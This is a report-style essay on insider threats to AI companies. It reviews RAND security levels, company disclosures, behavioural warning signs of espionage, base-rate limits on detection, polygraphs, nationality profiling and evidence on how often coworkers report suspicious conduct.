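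The best real-world figures come from a Microsoft system that looks for intrusions of all kinds, most of which don't involve insiders. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of the system's alerts and confirmed 80.1% of them. Some of the false alarms came from administrators doing legitimate work that looked like an attack. Insiders are probably harder to detect than outside intruders, who often do things that no employee would normally do. The grades also don't measure how many attacks the system missed.

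All of these methods are hard to use in a research laboratory, where people's habits are less steady than those of CERT's simulated office workers. A researcher may start a large job at midnight, copy terabytes between servers before a deadline and switch to a new project the next week. Many also leave AI agents running under their accounts overnight. Software needs time to learn what is normal for such a person, whose habits may have changed by then.

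An AI company will probably benefit more from narrow alerts on specific assets than from general monitoring for unusual behaviour. Copying weights off a guarded server is suspicious whoever does it, and Google's December 2023 alert about Linwei Ding's uploads was a narrow alert of this kind. Neither approach detects memorised secrets or activity on private devices.

### RAND's security levels and their successors

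The 2024 RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, gave the industry a common scale of five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic secrets in July 2026.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main protections for algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
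| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target | Ordinary good practice in large companies, with access according to need |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme, separated networks |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on travel and communication |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stricter versions of the level 4 measures, probably with government help |

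In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* put every AI company below security level 3, the level meant to protect against insiders. Outsiders can't check such claims well, and according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, it is impossible to say exactly which level each company has reached. An insider working for a state is also harder to stop than level 3 suggests, because the state can add its own money, hackers and training to the employee's access.

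A company can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2 because it thinks spies are more interested in the weights. Levels 4 and 5 disrupt research more when they cover secrets, because the restrictions must also apply to conversations, documents and remote work, as well as servers.

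Since 2025, much of the new work has been on level 5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme to reach it that would include staff security. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 that wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard is designed to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. The security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack and a deputy security chief at Anthropic contributed to it, though this doesn't mean they endorse every requirement or that their companies have adopted any. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) adds a design for level 5 buildings in which finished models would run.

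Vetting gets less attention. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to produce *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda for the whole field. They propose that the US government's AI Security Center share intelligence about insider threats with AI companies. Companies could also seek facility clearances, which allow a site to handle classified information, set up internal access tiers similar to government clearances, and appoint security officers to run them.

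The intelligence sharing would address the main weakness of private background checks. A regular channel might speed up warnings like the one Twitter reportedly received about Ali Alzabarah. Still, vetting was not among the experts' ten most important priorities. The top priority was a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states.

### What the companies publish about insiders

Anthropic is the most explicit about what its safeguards do not cover. It calls its current protections for dangerous models AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. When it introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, it said that two people would have to authorise access to model weights and that it would limit how fast data could leave the servers holding the weights. That month it also revised its safety policy so that ASL-3 did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Delaney and colleagues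 quote its February 2026 risk report, which kept sophisticated insiders "out of scope" because stopping them would take more investment in security than Anthropic had yet made. ASL-3 should therefore stop an ordinary employee who tries to copy the weights, but Anthropic does not promise that it would stop a capable employee working for a foreign intelligence service.

OpenAI's published framework for severe risks requires safeguards that hold up against malicious people inside and outside the company. After the Alfozan arrest, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company's security programme protects against insiders, criminals and states. The company added that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls. OpenAI doesn't identify any kind of insider in these statements that its safeguards can't stop. That omission is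 weak evidence that it is better protected than Anthropic, because a company can have the same gap without publishing it.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework bases its security recommendations on RAND's security levels. For models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, it recommends roughly level 2, which is below the level RAND designed to stop insiders. It reserves level 3 and above for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind doesn't list which insiders are excluded, so readers have to infer this from the recommended level. Google's ordinary corporate security also applies to its AI staff.

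Companies have good reason to publish little about their safeguards, because a detailed account would help a malicious insider. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies instead give regulators the details in confidence, including how many people have each kind of access, how many can use models without the usual safety filters, and how many the company has flagged as possible risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires the companies that sign it to protect against insider threats. California and New York require large developers to describe how they manage the risks of using their models internally, but set no minimum standard.

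### The privacy objection

Monitoring covers thousands of innocent people to find perhaps one who is guilty. Records of messages and web searches can reveal an illness, a pregnancy, a job search or an attempt to form a union. Personnel files also contain complaints and disputes. The US standards agency NIST, whose guidance Thiergart and colleagues build on, recommends that security teams use these files because grievances and conflicts at work often precede some kinds of insider crime. It also warns that this could raise serious privacy concerns and advises involving lawyers.

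Monitoring can harm the company too. Researchers who feel watched may stop reading outside their own project, which is often a source of new ideas. They may also keep quiet about a safety problem if collecting the evidence would trigger an alert.

Employees' consent to monitoring means little if refusing means losing the job, yet companies usually justify monitoring by citing that consent and their ownership of the computers. European law requires more than this. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose company had read his private messages on a work account, because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the company had warned him in advance or had a good enough reason to read them.

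Monitoring can be narrow. A company can record who opens guarded files without reading anyone's messages, and hide employees' names from analysts until an alert passes a set threshold. It can also forbid managers to use these records in performance reviews, and delete old ones. Thiergart and colleagues recommend matching monitoring to the job, with periodic checks for most staff and intensive monitoring only for those with the closest access to the model weights. Least privilege, which means giving staff only the access their jobs require, also helps because a company has less reason to watch people who can't reach anything valuable.

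Monitoring access works well for model weights, which sit on a few servers that a company can watch without learning much about its employees' private lives, but it works badly for secrets that employees know by memory. To detect leaks of those secrets, a company would have to listen to conversations. This would expose far more of its employees' lives, and the company would still have to guess which friendly chats about work were leaks.

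## Behavioural warning signs and how much they reveal

Software can't detect what an employee has memorised, so security teams also look for warning signs in how people behave. Official guidance lists dozens of these signs, from heavy drinking to sudden wealth. Most of the evidence for them comes from studies of American government employees whom investigators had already caught.

### The critical-path model

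The widely used critical-path model describes how a troubled employee becomes a dangerous one. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) divides the path into four stages that tend to come in order, with the risk growing at each.

The path starts with personal predispositions, which people bring to the job. They include psychiatric conditions that affect judgement, trouble getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, and ties to people who might want to harm the employer. John Walker, who passed US Navy secrets to the Soviet Union, had enlisted after he was arrested in 1955 for burgling a petrol station and a judge let him choose between the armed forces and jail.

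Stresses come next, meaning events at home, at work or in a person's finances that take effort to adjust to. Thomas Dolce, a civilian army employee, did most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, not long after his mother's sudden death. Happy events that bring new responsibilities, such as a promotion or a new baby, also count.

A person under stress may then start to behave in ways that managers and colleagues can see, such as arguing, missing work, breaking security rules or hiding foreign travel. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who spied for Israel, threatened to sue his supervisor and told dramatic lies about kidnapping and torture. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of attacks on computer systems in which employers had already noticed such behaviour in 80% of the offenders.

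In the last stage, the employer responds in a way that makes matters worse. Managers may do too little, as when the US Army took away Chelsea Manning's weapon after a violent episode but let her keep her access to classified files. Managers may also be too harsh. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' communications, and several years later he hacked its systems. He said the security staff's rude and angry treatment had humiliated him and motivated the attacks.

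The act itself usually takes preparation, which other people may notice. In a study of attacks on financial firms' computer systems, someone else had specific information about the insider's plans in 31% of cases. A co-worker had it in 64% of those cases, or about a fifth of all the attacks. CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* describes a later version of the model that also covers "crime scripts", the practical steps by which insiders carry out their plans.

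Shaw and Sellers built the model from a wide mix of cases, including spies such as Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, the leakers Manning and Edward Snowden, saboteurs of computer systems, and two men who shot colleagues at US military sites. The three cases they examine in detail are Manning, one of the gunmen, and Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British in 1780. None of them much resembles an engineer who copies training code to start a company. Some of the statistics come from an unpublished manuscript, so it is hard to check how its author chose the cases.

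Shaw and Sellers's boldest claim is that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. This is difficult to test, because an investigator who already knows that someone betrayed an employer can nearly always find some maladjustment in their past. Shaw and Sellers are more cautious about prediction, writing that only a small minority of people with these predispositions ever do harm and that nobody has convincingly shown that specialists can predict who will. They recommend the model mainly for assessing employees who have already come to a security team's attention.

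### What American spies had in common

The US Department of Defense created the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, after the Walker case, and the centre has collected cases of spying by Americans for decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for the centre, analyses 209 people. Most had passed government secrets to a foreign state, but the group also included leakers and people who stole trade secrets.

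Trouble with debt was the most common problem in the months before people began spying, affecting 68 of them (33%). Twenty had marital problems, 20 started an affair, and 36 struck the people around them as greedy. Once they were spying, 44 (21%) showed wealth that their known income didn't explain.

Herbig describes a personal problem that grows into a crisis over some months, until a small event, such as one more bill from a divorce lawyer, pushes the person to act. But the data contain few such triggers. Herbig recorded a sudden financial crisis for 16 people, a conflict for 16, a separation or divorce for five and a threat for two. These counts cover at most 39 of the 209 people. Many of the others may have had triggers that went unrecorded, because the study relied mainly on press reports, books and other public sources, which might not mention a spy's debts.

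Money has also become a less reliable clue. It was the main or only motive for 63% of the people who began spying in the 1980s, but for 37% of those who began after 1989. Another 35% of the newer group acted mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause. About two-thirds of the newer group received no payment, so a company that looked for new cars and expensive holidays would miss most of them.

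*Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (Lang, 2022) reviews more than 35 years of research by PERSEREC, which Lang directs, and by others. Of more than 200 convicted spies, all except Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, seem to have joined the government with no plan to betray it. The others developed debts, grievances or divided loyalties after passing their first background check. Some told researchers that they saw the five years between checks as a chance to misbehave.

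Planted employees may look quite different. In *Tackling the Insider Threat*, Catrantzos (2010) consulted a panel of experienced professionals and concluded that a prepared infiltrator could do an organisation more damage than a disgruntled employee. An infiltrator need not be in debt or angry with a manager, and a disciplined one can avoid the mistakes that give others away. This is consistent with Lang's figures, which count only convicted spies and so would leave out the most careful infiltrators. The panel was judging how much harm an infiltrator could do, so its opinion can't show how many there are.

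### Signs tied to secrets and signs of personal trouble

Debt, drinking and grievances are mostly signs that a person might be open to recruitment. Other warning signs suggest that the person is already taking secrets. A US Army list that Herbig quotes has several of these, including unreported contact with foreign officials outside the person's duties and attempts to get information the person has no need to know.

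Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii, showed both weak and strong warning signs. In 2011, at 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference and began an affair with her. He later asked his wife for a divorce. The affair and the divorce request would not have distinguished him from many other men his age. But Bishop's security clearance required him to disclose foreign contacts, and he wrote a masculine version of the woman's name on the form to hide who she was. He also took classified documents home so that he could answer her questions. These acts broke rules that most cleared employees follow, and they were directly connected to the secrets he gave her.

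The evidence on personal troubles mostly consists of how common they were among known spies. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol. Nine of the 24 said they drank more while spying, so in some cases the spying may have caused the drinking. Shaw and Sellers also cite a finding that 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before giving secret information to a foreign government. But a "bad experience" could be a poor performance review, a stressful office or a quarrel with a colleague, and most people who spend several years in a job have at least one of those.

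The studies give fewer counts for signs tied to secrets. Herbig's table of crises and triggers, for example, doesn't include unauthorised copying or unreported contacts. But there is better reason to expect these signs to work, because an insider can steal a secret without being in debt but not without getting hold of it. The evidence doesn't have to come from a computer. Lang cites a PERSEREC study of people who removed sensitive material, 73% of whom used no technology. They usually hid the material in a bag or their clothing, which a colleague might notice. Eleven people memorised the information instead, which would have left nothing to notice.

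Signs tied to secrets can have innocent explanations too. Lang points out that someone who tries to open files outside their own job may be a thief or just keen to learn about the organisation. An employer can make such signs more informative by setting clear rules. If researchers know that they must ask before copying another team's code, and asking is quick, most honest researchers will ask, so anyone who copies without asking will stand out more. But if getting permission takes a week, honest people will start ignoring the rule too, and the security team will learn very little from a violation.

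### Hindsight and the missing comparison

Like the company cases, studies of known spies don't show how often innocent people have the same signs. Catrantzos criticises research into insiders' personalities and circumstances for not explaining why most people with the same background never betray anyone.

How much debt reveals about an employee depends on how common it is among honest staff. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is a spy and, as in Herbig's data, 33% of spies have trouble with debt. If 20% of honest employees also have it, an employee with debt trouble has about a 1 in 600 chance of being a spy. If only 2% do, the chance is about 1 in 60. Herbig's data can't show which estimate is closer, because they include no innocent people.

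An employer can estimate how often honest staff show a warning sign by measuring how common it is across the whole workforce, since nearly all staff are honest. For example, before deciding that copying files from another project is suspicious, a security team could count how many employees did it last month. Measuring how often compromised employees show the sign is much harder, because a company may never have caught one.

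Hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that earlier events pointed to an outcome once it is known, makes weak signs look stronger. After an arrest, investigators and reporters search one person's life for signs of trouble, but not the lives of that person's colleagues. Shaw and Sellers warn about this effect, but their article also shows how easily it can happen. They treat Montes's travel as a possible sign, including the summers she spent with her family in Puerto Rico. Puerto Rico is a US territory, and before her arrest few employers would have been concerned about an American visiting relatives there.

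The spies' own accounts have a similar problem. Herbig notes that after their arrest, spies tend to describe their motives in ways that make them look better. A man who spied for money may cite an insult from his manager, which the database then records as a grievance.

### The base-rate calculation

The base rate here is the share of staff who are compromised. When it is very low, most people who show even a good warning sign will be innocent. Three numbers determine what share of the staff who show a sign are compromised: the base rate *b*, the share *d* of compromised staff who show the sign, and the share *f* of other staff who show it.

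Share of flagged staff who are compromised = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

In a company with 3,000 staff, three of them compromised, a sign that appears in 80% of compromised staff and 2% of the rest would flag an average of 2.4 compromised people (80% of 3) and about 60 innocent ones (2% of 2,997). Only about 4% of the 62 people flagged would be compromised. These inputs are illustrative and assume an unusually accurate sign.

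A second sign can help a great deal. Suppose it appears in 60% of compromised staff and 3% of the others. If the two signs are independent, 1.4 of the 2.4 compromised people would show both, along with 1.8 of the 60 innocent ones. Among people with both signs, the share who are compromised rises to about 44%. But a company that requires both signs would miss more than half of its three compromised employees.

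Two signs are independent if having one doesn't make the other more likely, among innocent people and among compromised people alike. Many obvious pairs aren't independent. For example, a researcher with a deadline will both work at midnight and download unusual amounts of data. If 30% of the innocent people with the first sign also had the second, instead of 3%, about 18 innocent people would show both, and only 7% of the people with both signs would be compromised. If the second sign always came with the first, it would add no information and the figure would stay at 4%.

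The base rate matters just as much, and nobody knows what it is at an AI company. Lang estimates that the United States has convicted about 200 spies out of at least 20 million people who have held security clearances since the Second World War, or one in 100,000. That figure leaves out spies who were never caught, and the government vets its cleared staff more thoroughly than a company can. The table repeats the calculation with different base rates and the same two independent signs.

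| Share of staff who are compromised | Compromised share of people with the first sign | Compromised share of people with both signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 29% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04% | 0.8% |

At the lowest rate, a company would investigate about 2,500 people with the first sign for every one who was compromised. Lang concludes that spying is too rare to predict with a statistically valid model.

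Long lists of signs also flag many innocent people. If a list has 30 independent signs and each appears in 2% of innocent staff, about 45% of innocent staff will show at least one. In the company of 3,000, that is more than 1,300 people. A manager who already dislikes an employee can easily find a sign that fits.

### The polygraph

Governments have faced this calculation with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether polygraph tests could find spies among staff at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories.

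The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which it considered better than real polygraph screening could achieve. If examiners set the test to catch 80% of the spies, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees would fail, or about one spy for every 200 people who fail.

Examiners could make the test harder to fail. Only 41 people would then fail, but just two of them would be spies, and the other eight spies would pass. This version would classify more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but a test that passed everyone would classify 99.9% correctly, because only 10 people in 10,000 are spies.

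Results in practice would probably be worse, because the council based its estimates on 57 studies, most of which used mock crimes in laboratories, where participants had little at stake. It also found reason to think that trained spies could beat the test. Cuban intelligence tried to prepare its agents to do so. According to Herbig, Montes practised taking polygraphs while training in Cuba in 1985, and she went on to spy from inside the US Defense Intelligence Agency for many years.

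The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening their staff. Any agency that still used it should treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation, not as grounds for action against the employee. The council accepted that the test might deter some people or lead them to confess, because those effects depend on people believing that it works. Congress had already directed the Energy Department to revamp its polygraph programme, taking the council's review into account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

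A 1988 US law bars most private employers from screening their staff with polygraphs, although government agencies are exempt. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) reports an estimate from Senate testimony that, before the ban, 400,000 workers a year suffered consequences at work after wrongly failing a test. An AI company that used a behavioural risk score instead of a polygraph would avoid the ban, but it would still wrongly flag innocent staff.

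### Nationality as a proxy

Some errors fall more heavily on particular groups. The National Research Council found evidence that truthful people who are from stigmatised groups, or whom others believe to be guilty, may show the polygraph responses expected of liars. An employer that uses nationality as a warning sign deliberately directs suspicion at particular groups, which leads to the same kind of error.

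The argument for treating foreign birth as a warning sign usually starts from statistics like those of the Cato Institute, an American think tank. It identified 1,485 people who spied on US soil from 1990 to 2019, for states or for commercial purposes. Of these, 890 (60%) were foreign-born, although only about one US resident in seven was born abroad. Where investigators looked may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

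Even if the whole difference is real, it is of almost no use to an AI company. Suppose that 40% of the 3,000 staff in the earlier example and 60% of the compromised employees were born abroad. A security team that treated foreign birth as a warning sign would flag 1,200 people, of whom 1.8 on average, or 0.15%, would be compromised, compared with 0.1% of all staff. It would also miss the other 1.2, who were born in the United States.

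Shaw and Sellers list emigration from an area associated with an adversary among the possible signs, along with study, tourism and family visits there. At an AI laboratory, this would cover many researchers for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Spies born in the United States also had foreign ties. Among the Americans in Herbig's data who began spying after 1989, 19 born in the United States and 20 naturalised citizens had business or professional connections abroad.

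Foreign intelligence services can recruit people who don't fit the profile. Herbig describes a case in which a Chinese official used Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman originally from Taiwan, to obtain information from two American defence officials. One of them, Gregg Bergersen, was a Navy veteran who gambled and hoped for a well-paid job after retiring. He believed his information was going to Taiwan. A security team watching only Chinese-born staff would have had no reason to look at him.

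Profiling by nationality can also make a company less safe. If a foreign official threatens an employee's parents, the company needs to know quickly, and the employee is the person most likely to tell it. An employee who expects suspicion because of their passport has a good reason to keep quiet. The company can instead ask staff of every nationality to report approaches and threats from foreign officials, and offer help to anyone who does, so that it learns about actual pressure rather than trying to infer it from nationality.

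### What a weak sign justifies

A weak sign can justify a response that takes little time and would do little harm if the person is innocent. In the example above, 62 people showed the first sign. Talking to each of them for an hour would take 62 hours and might help some of them with a debt, a bereavement or a bad manager. If the company dismissed all 62 instead, it would lose about 60 innocent people, and the harm to them could last for years. It might also give some of them a reason to attack the company. According to Shaw and Sellers, dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the incidents in a study of sabotage against critical computer systems.

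Lang recommends sorting cases quickly. If someone seems about to do harm, the company refers the case to security staff or the police. If someone is struggling, the company offers support without punishment. If the sign turns out to mean nothing, the company promptly removes the flag so that the person doesn't remain under suspicion. The team that makes these decisions should include specialists in personnel and clinical psychology as well as security, because they can recognise other explanations for many signs. Slurred speech and confusion, for instance, may come from drinking or from low blood sugar in a person with diabetes.

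Supporting distressed staff can be worthwhile even if it never prevents a theft. ATARC's *Insider Risk 2025 Update* (2025) summarises a discussion among security practitioners, in which one participant said that their agency had prevented several suicides by looking for early signs of distress. This is one person's account, with no comparison group.

The offer of help has to be genuine. About one in five American adults has a mental illness in any given year, and Lang stresses that the most common conditions pose virtually no security risk. If employees think that seeing a therapist will put them on a list, some will go without treatment and get worse. Outsiders can also exploit what employees keep secret. Herbig notes that foreign agents once blackmailed Americans by threatening to reveal that they were gay, and that this stopped working as homosexuality became more accepted.

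A weak sign doesn't justify an accusation, a search of private messages or a permanent mark in a personnel file. Stronger evidence can justify faster action. For example, if an employee copies model weights off a guarded server without permission, the company can suspend their access immediately and investigate afterwards.

The order of these steps matters when a sign involves secrets, because a conversation can also warn a guilty person. Ali Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter's managers confronted him, and Linwei Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing after Google questioned him about his uploads. When secrets are involved, a security team should check the person's recent access to sensitive files, and limit it if necessary, before anyone asks them about the sign.

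## How often colleagues notice and report

Colleagues are well placed to notice warning signs, because they know who has started staying late, who asks about other teams' projects and who photographs a screen. But in the workplaces researchers have studied, people rarely report these signs, even where the rules require it.

### What colleagues tell investigators

The most detailed evidence comes from the US government, which requires people with security clearances to report colleagues' behaviour that might matter to security. The Defense Department has applied this rule to supervisors since at least 1979 and to coworkers since 1987. In a study for PERSEREC, *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) examined how well the rule worked. They interviewed 45 security officials and other managers at 20 federal agencies, held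 six focus groups with 20 supervisors and 19 coworkers, and closely reviewed 49 case files. Most of their figures come from earlier studies they collected.

The government periodically reinvestigates clearance holders and interviews people who know them. One of the earlier studies sampled 4,721 reinvestigation files from four agencies. Depending on the agency, coworkers gave relevant information in 1% to 3% of the cases in which investigators interviewed them, supervisors in 2% to 5%, and former spouses in 16% to 29%. But investigators interviewed former spouses in very few cases, perhaps mostly when they already suspected a problem.

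Most people under review probably had nothing to hide, so these figures don't show that coworkers hid something in 97% of cases. A study of 864 people avoids this difficulty because each had lost a clearance over a serious problem. Coworkers still supplied only about 1% of the damaging information, less than any other source. The people under investigation supplied 16% to 19% of it themselves. Supervisors supplied 13% in the armed forces but only 4% or 5% among civilian employees and contractors, probably because military commanders traditionally know more about their subordinates' lives. The supervisors' share may include things that coworkers first told them.

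In a 1991 study, military security managers rated coworkers' willingness to report at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and supervisors' at 5.8. They rated the usefulness of the information higher, at 5.7 for coworkers and 7.1 for supervisors. The managers whom Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed a decade later also said that coworkers very rarely reported anyone, but this was an impression, since none of their agencies kept count.

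Wood and Marshall-Mies chose the 49 case files because each contained relevant information from a supervisor or coworker. In about a tenth of the files, a current coworker reported something that no other kind of source had, such as carelessness with classified documents or a foreign contact. Coworkers whom investigators found by asking around did so about as often, but those the employee had named as references seldom did. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a company rechecking its staff should talk to colleagues the employee didn't choose.

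### Clear breaches and private troubles

Focus group participants accepted a duty to report, but not for everything on the government's list. They said they would report stolen secrets, unexplained wealth or a threat of violence. They were much less willing to report drinking, a failing marriage or a mental illness. One supervisor guessed that for every alcohol or emotional problem reported, 100 went unreported. A coworker described a man who reeked of alcohol in the lift. Everyone knew about his drinking, and it continued even after managers had disciplined him.

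People kept quiet about such troubles partly because they couldn't see how they related to spying. They also feared what would happen to the colleague, since someone who loses a clearance usually can't do the job any more. One supervisor joked, "With Security, it's the death penalty!" Many supervisors preferred to counsel the employee themselves or go to the personnel department, which had milder options.

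Colleagues' reluctance to report debt and drinking is mostly sound, because these are such weak signs of spying that a security team loses little without the reports. The psychologist Theodore Sarbin, who reviewed the research on informing for PERSEREC, went further, arguing that people learn from childhood to despise informers and that asking them to report colleagues' private conduct was both unreasonable and unproductive. Not reporting does more harm to the troubled employee, who may miss an offer of help, than to the security team.

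The claim that people would report a clear breach is harder to accept. Security staff at each site chose whom to invite to the focus groups, and participants spoke in front of colleagues, so they had reason to sound dutiful. Some also set a high standard for what counted as clear. One coworker would report a private matter only if it was linked to security, and added, "I'd have to be able to prove it". Others wanted to be very sure of their facts before reporting anyone. Someone who has only seen a colleague carry a bag out of the building couldn't meet that standard, because they can't be sure what was in the bag.

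### What colleagues saw of three spies

At the US Navy, Jonathan Pollard lied about his dealings with another agency, was late with his work, and requested so many Top Secret documents that the clerk who logged them could hardly keep up. His supervisor concluded that he was a bad employee and decided to get rid of him. The supervisor began to suspect a security problem only when a coworker reported seeing Pollard leave late on a Friday afternoon with a package of Top Secret material and get into a car with his wife. The investigation that followed led to Pollard's arrest.

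Jerry Whitworth's colleagues probably saw more than Pollard's did. Whitworth, a Navy communications specialist, belonged to John Walker's spy ring. Colleagues saw him monitoring and copying a sensitive communications line without permission, saw classified papers in his personal locker, and knew he took such papers home. They assumed he was trying to keep up with his work, and none of them reported him before his arrest.

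The focus groups said they would report breaches of this kind. Whitworth's colleagues seem to have noticed them easily but found an innocent explanation. Colleagues could find the same explanation for an engineer who copies training code to a personal laptop, and they will usually be right.

Jeffrey Carney, who spied on the US Air Force for East Germany, later wished that someone had reported him. In an interview from prison, he said that if a colleague had told his supervisor that he had a problem and wasn't handling it well, this would have stopped him "at least for a while". His account, like other spies' accounts of themselves, may be self-serving, but it complicates the advice to leave private troubles alone. People are least willing to make the sort of report he described, about a troubled colleague whom a supervisor might have helped.

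### What Jack Teixeira's unit knew

Jack Teixeira's case shows that a colleague can speak up without the information reaching anyone who can use it. Teixeira was a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard whose job gave him access to a Top Secret network. He posted classified information in a Discord chat group, and the FBI believes he began in February 2022. Agents arrested him on 13 April 2023. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

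According to the Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), people in his unit noticed suspicious conduct four times:

- In July or August 2022, someone saw him reading intelligence reports that he didn't need for his work. His supervisor heard about it but wrote nothing down.
- On 15 September, a member of the unit saw him reading intelligence again and copying something onto a sticky note. He was told to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he did. His supervisor and another member recorded the incident in a memo.
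- On 25 October, he asked unusually detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer others with information that he shouldn't have had. His superiors ordered him to stop his research and wrote a second memo.
- On 30 January 2023, a member of the unit caught him reading intelligence once more. This led to a third memo, and more senior members of the squadron learned of three of the four incidents. After some discussion, the squadron gave security officials a much milder version of events and none of the memos.

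Teixeira's coworkers did much of what the rules are meant to encourage. They noticed conduct directly tied to secrets, and his supervisor learned of it each time. But the supervisors didn't pass the information on. The inspector general concluded that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain knew they had to tell security officials and deliberately didn't, fearing that those officials might "overreact". Others wrongly thought that telling a supervisor was enough, because the Air Force's rules on reporting were inconsistent. Formal discipline for airmen in Teixeira's position also needed approval from a unit in another state, which made an informal memo the easier choice.

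If the unit had reported the September incident properly, security officials could have restricted his access seven months before his arrest. That would not have prevented any leaks in the first half of 2022, before anyone is known to have noticed his conduct.

The signs were also less obvious then than they look now. The unit encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered, which made curiosity about intelligence seem normal. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure* found no evidence that Teixeira's superiors knew about the leaks themselves. They may have thought they were dealing with a nosy airman who ignored orders. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people over the leaks.

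### Stated intentions and actual conduct

In a survey that Wood and Marshall-Mies cite, about four-fifths of Americans said they would report a coworker who broke security rules. Half of these would report immediately, while the other half would first ask the coworker to stop and report only if the conduct continued. Asking first is considerate to a careless colleague, but it warns a spy and gives them time to destroy evidence.

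People who have actually seen misconduct report it less often. In 1992 the Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency, asked 13,432 government employees whether they had seen various kinds of wrongdoing in the past year and whether they had reported it. Four of the categories resemble insider misconduct.

| What the employee observed | Number who observed it | Share of them who reported it |
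|---|---|---|
| Use of an official position for personal benefit | 281 | 35% |
| Theft of government property | 140 | 37% |
| Theft of government funds | 47 | 53% |
| Bribes or kickbacks | 23 | 78% |

About 39% of these 491 observers reported what they saw, usually to a manager. The true share may be lower, since people like to remember themselves as having spoken up. Wood and Marshall-Mies think the seriousness of the offence explains the differences between the rows. This is plausible, although the figure for bribes rests on only 23 people. Clearer evidence may also matter, because an envelope of cash has fewer innocent explanations than a laptop taken home.

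One experiment measured reporting directly instead of relying on what people said about themselves. In 2020, psychologists at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, sent three LinkedIn messages, each more suspicious than the last, to 300 randomly chosen employees of a company near Washington. The messages seemed to come from a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. No more than 39% reported the approach, according to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*.

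Most of these employees did nothing, even though a report could hardly have hurt anyone they knew. Loyalty therefore can't be the whole reason people don't report. Some probably never read the messages, took them for ordinary spam or didn't know where to send them, and similar problems must explain some of the failures to report colleagues.

MITRE then tested whether practice would help. In *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (2024), 72 of its employees read the usual security slides, and half of them also spent about five weeks receiving test messages and feedback on which ones they should have reported. Both groups then received more test messages over 12 months, without knowing the study was still running. Those who had practised reported 54.7% of the malicious messages, compared with 31.0% for the others. They also reported more of the harmless messages,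 18.2% compared with 8.5%.

The increase in false alarms matters if most messages are harmless. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 messages are malicious. Practice would raise correct reports from 31 to about 55, but it would also raise mistaken ones from about 840 to 1,800. A mistaken report about an email takes an analyst a few minutes. A company that trained staff in a similar way to report colleagues would have to consider how each mistaken report affects an innocent person.

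### Banks and other private employers

Private companies resemble AI developers more closely than the armed forces do. Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025), in *The pull to do nothing would be strong*, interviewed people at 16 financial services organisations about reporting a coworker who might be an insider threat. They found confusion about how reporting worked, and some participants said both that they would report a colleague and that they wouldn't. Holden and colleagues conclude that employees do want to report such conduct, "but not at their own expense". The interviews were about attitudes rather than behaviour, and the researchers call the evidence on how often anyone uses these reporting systems slim.

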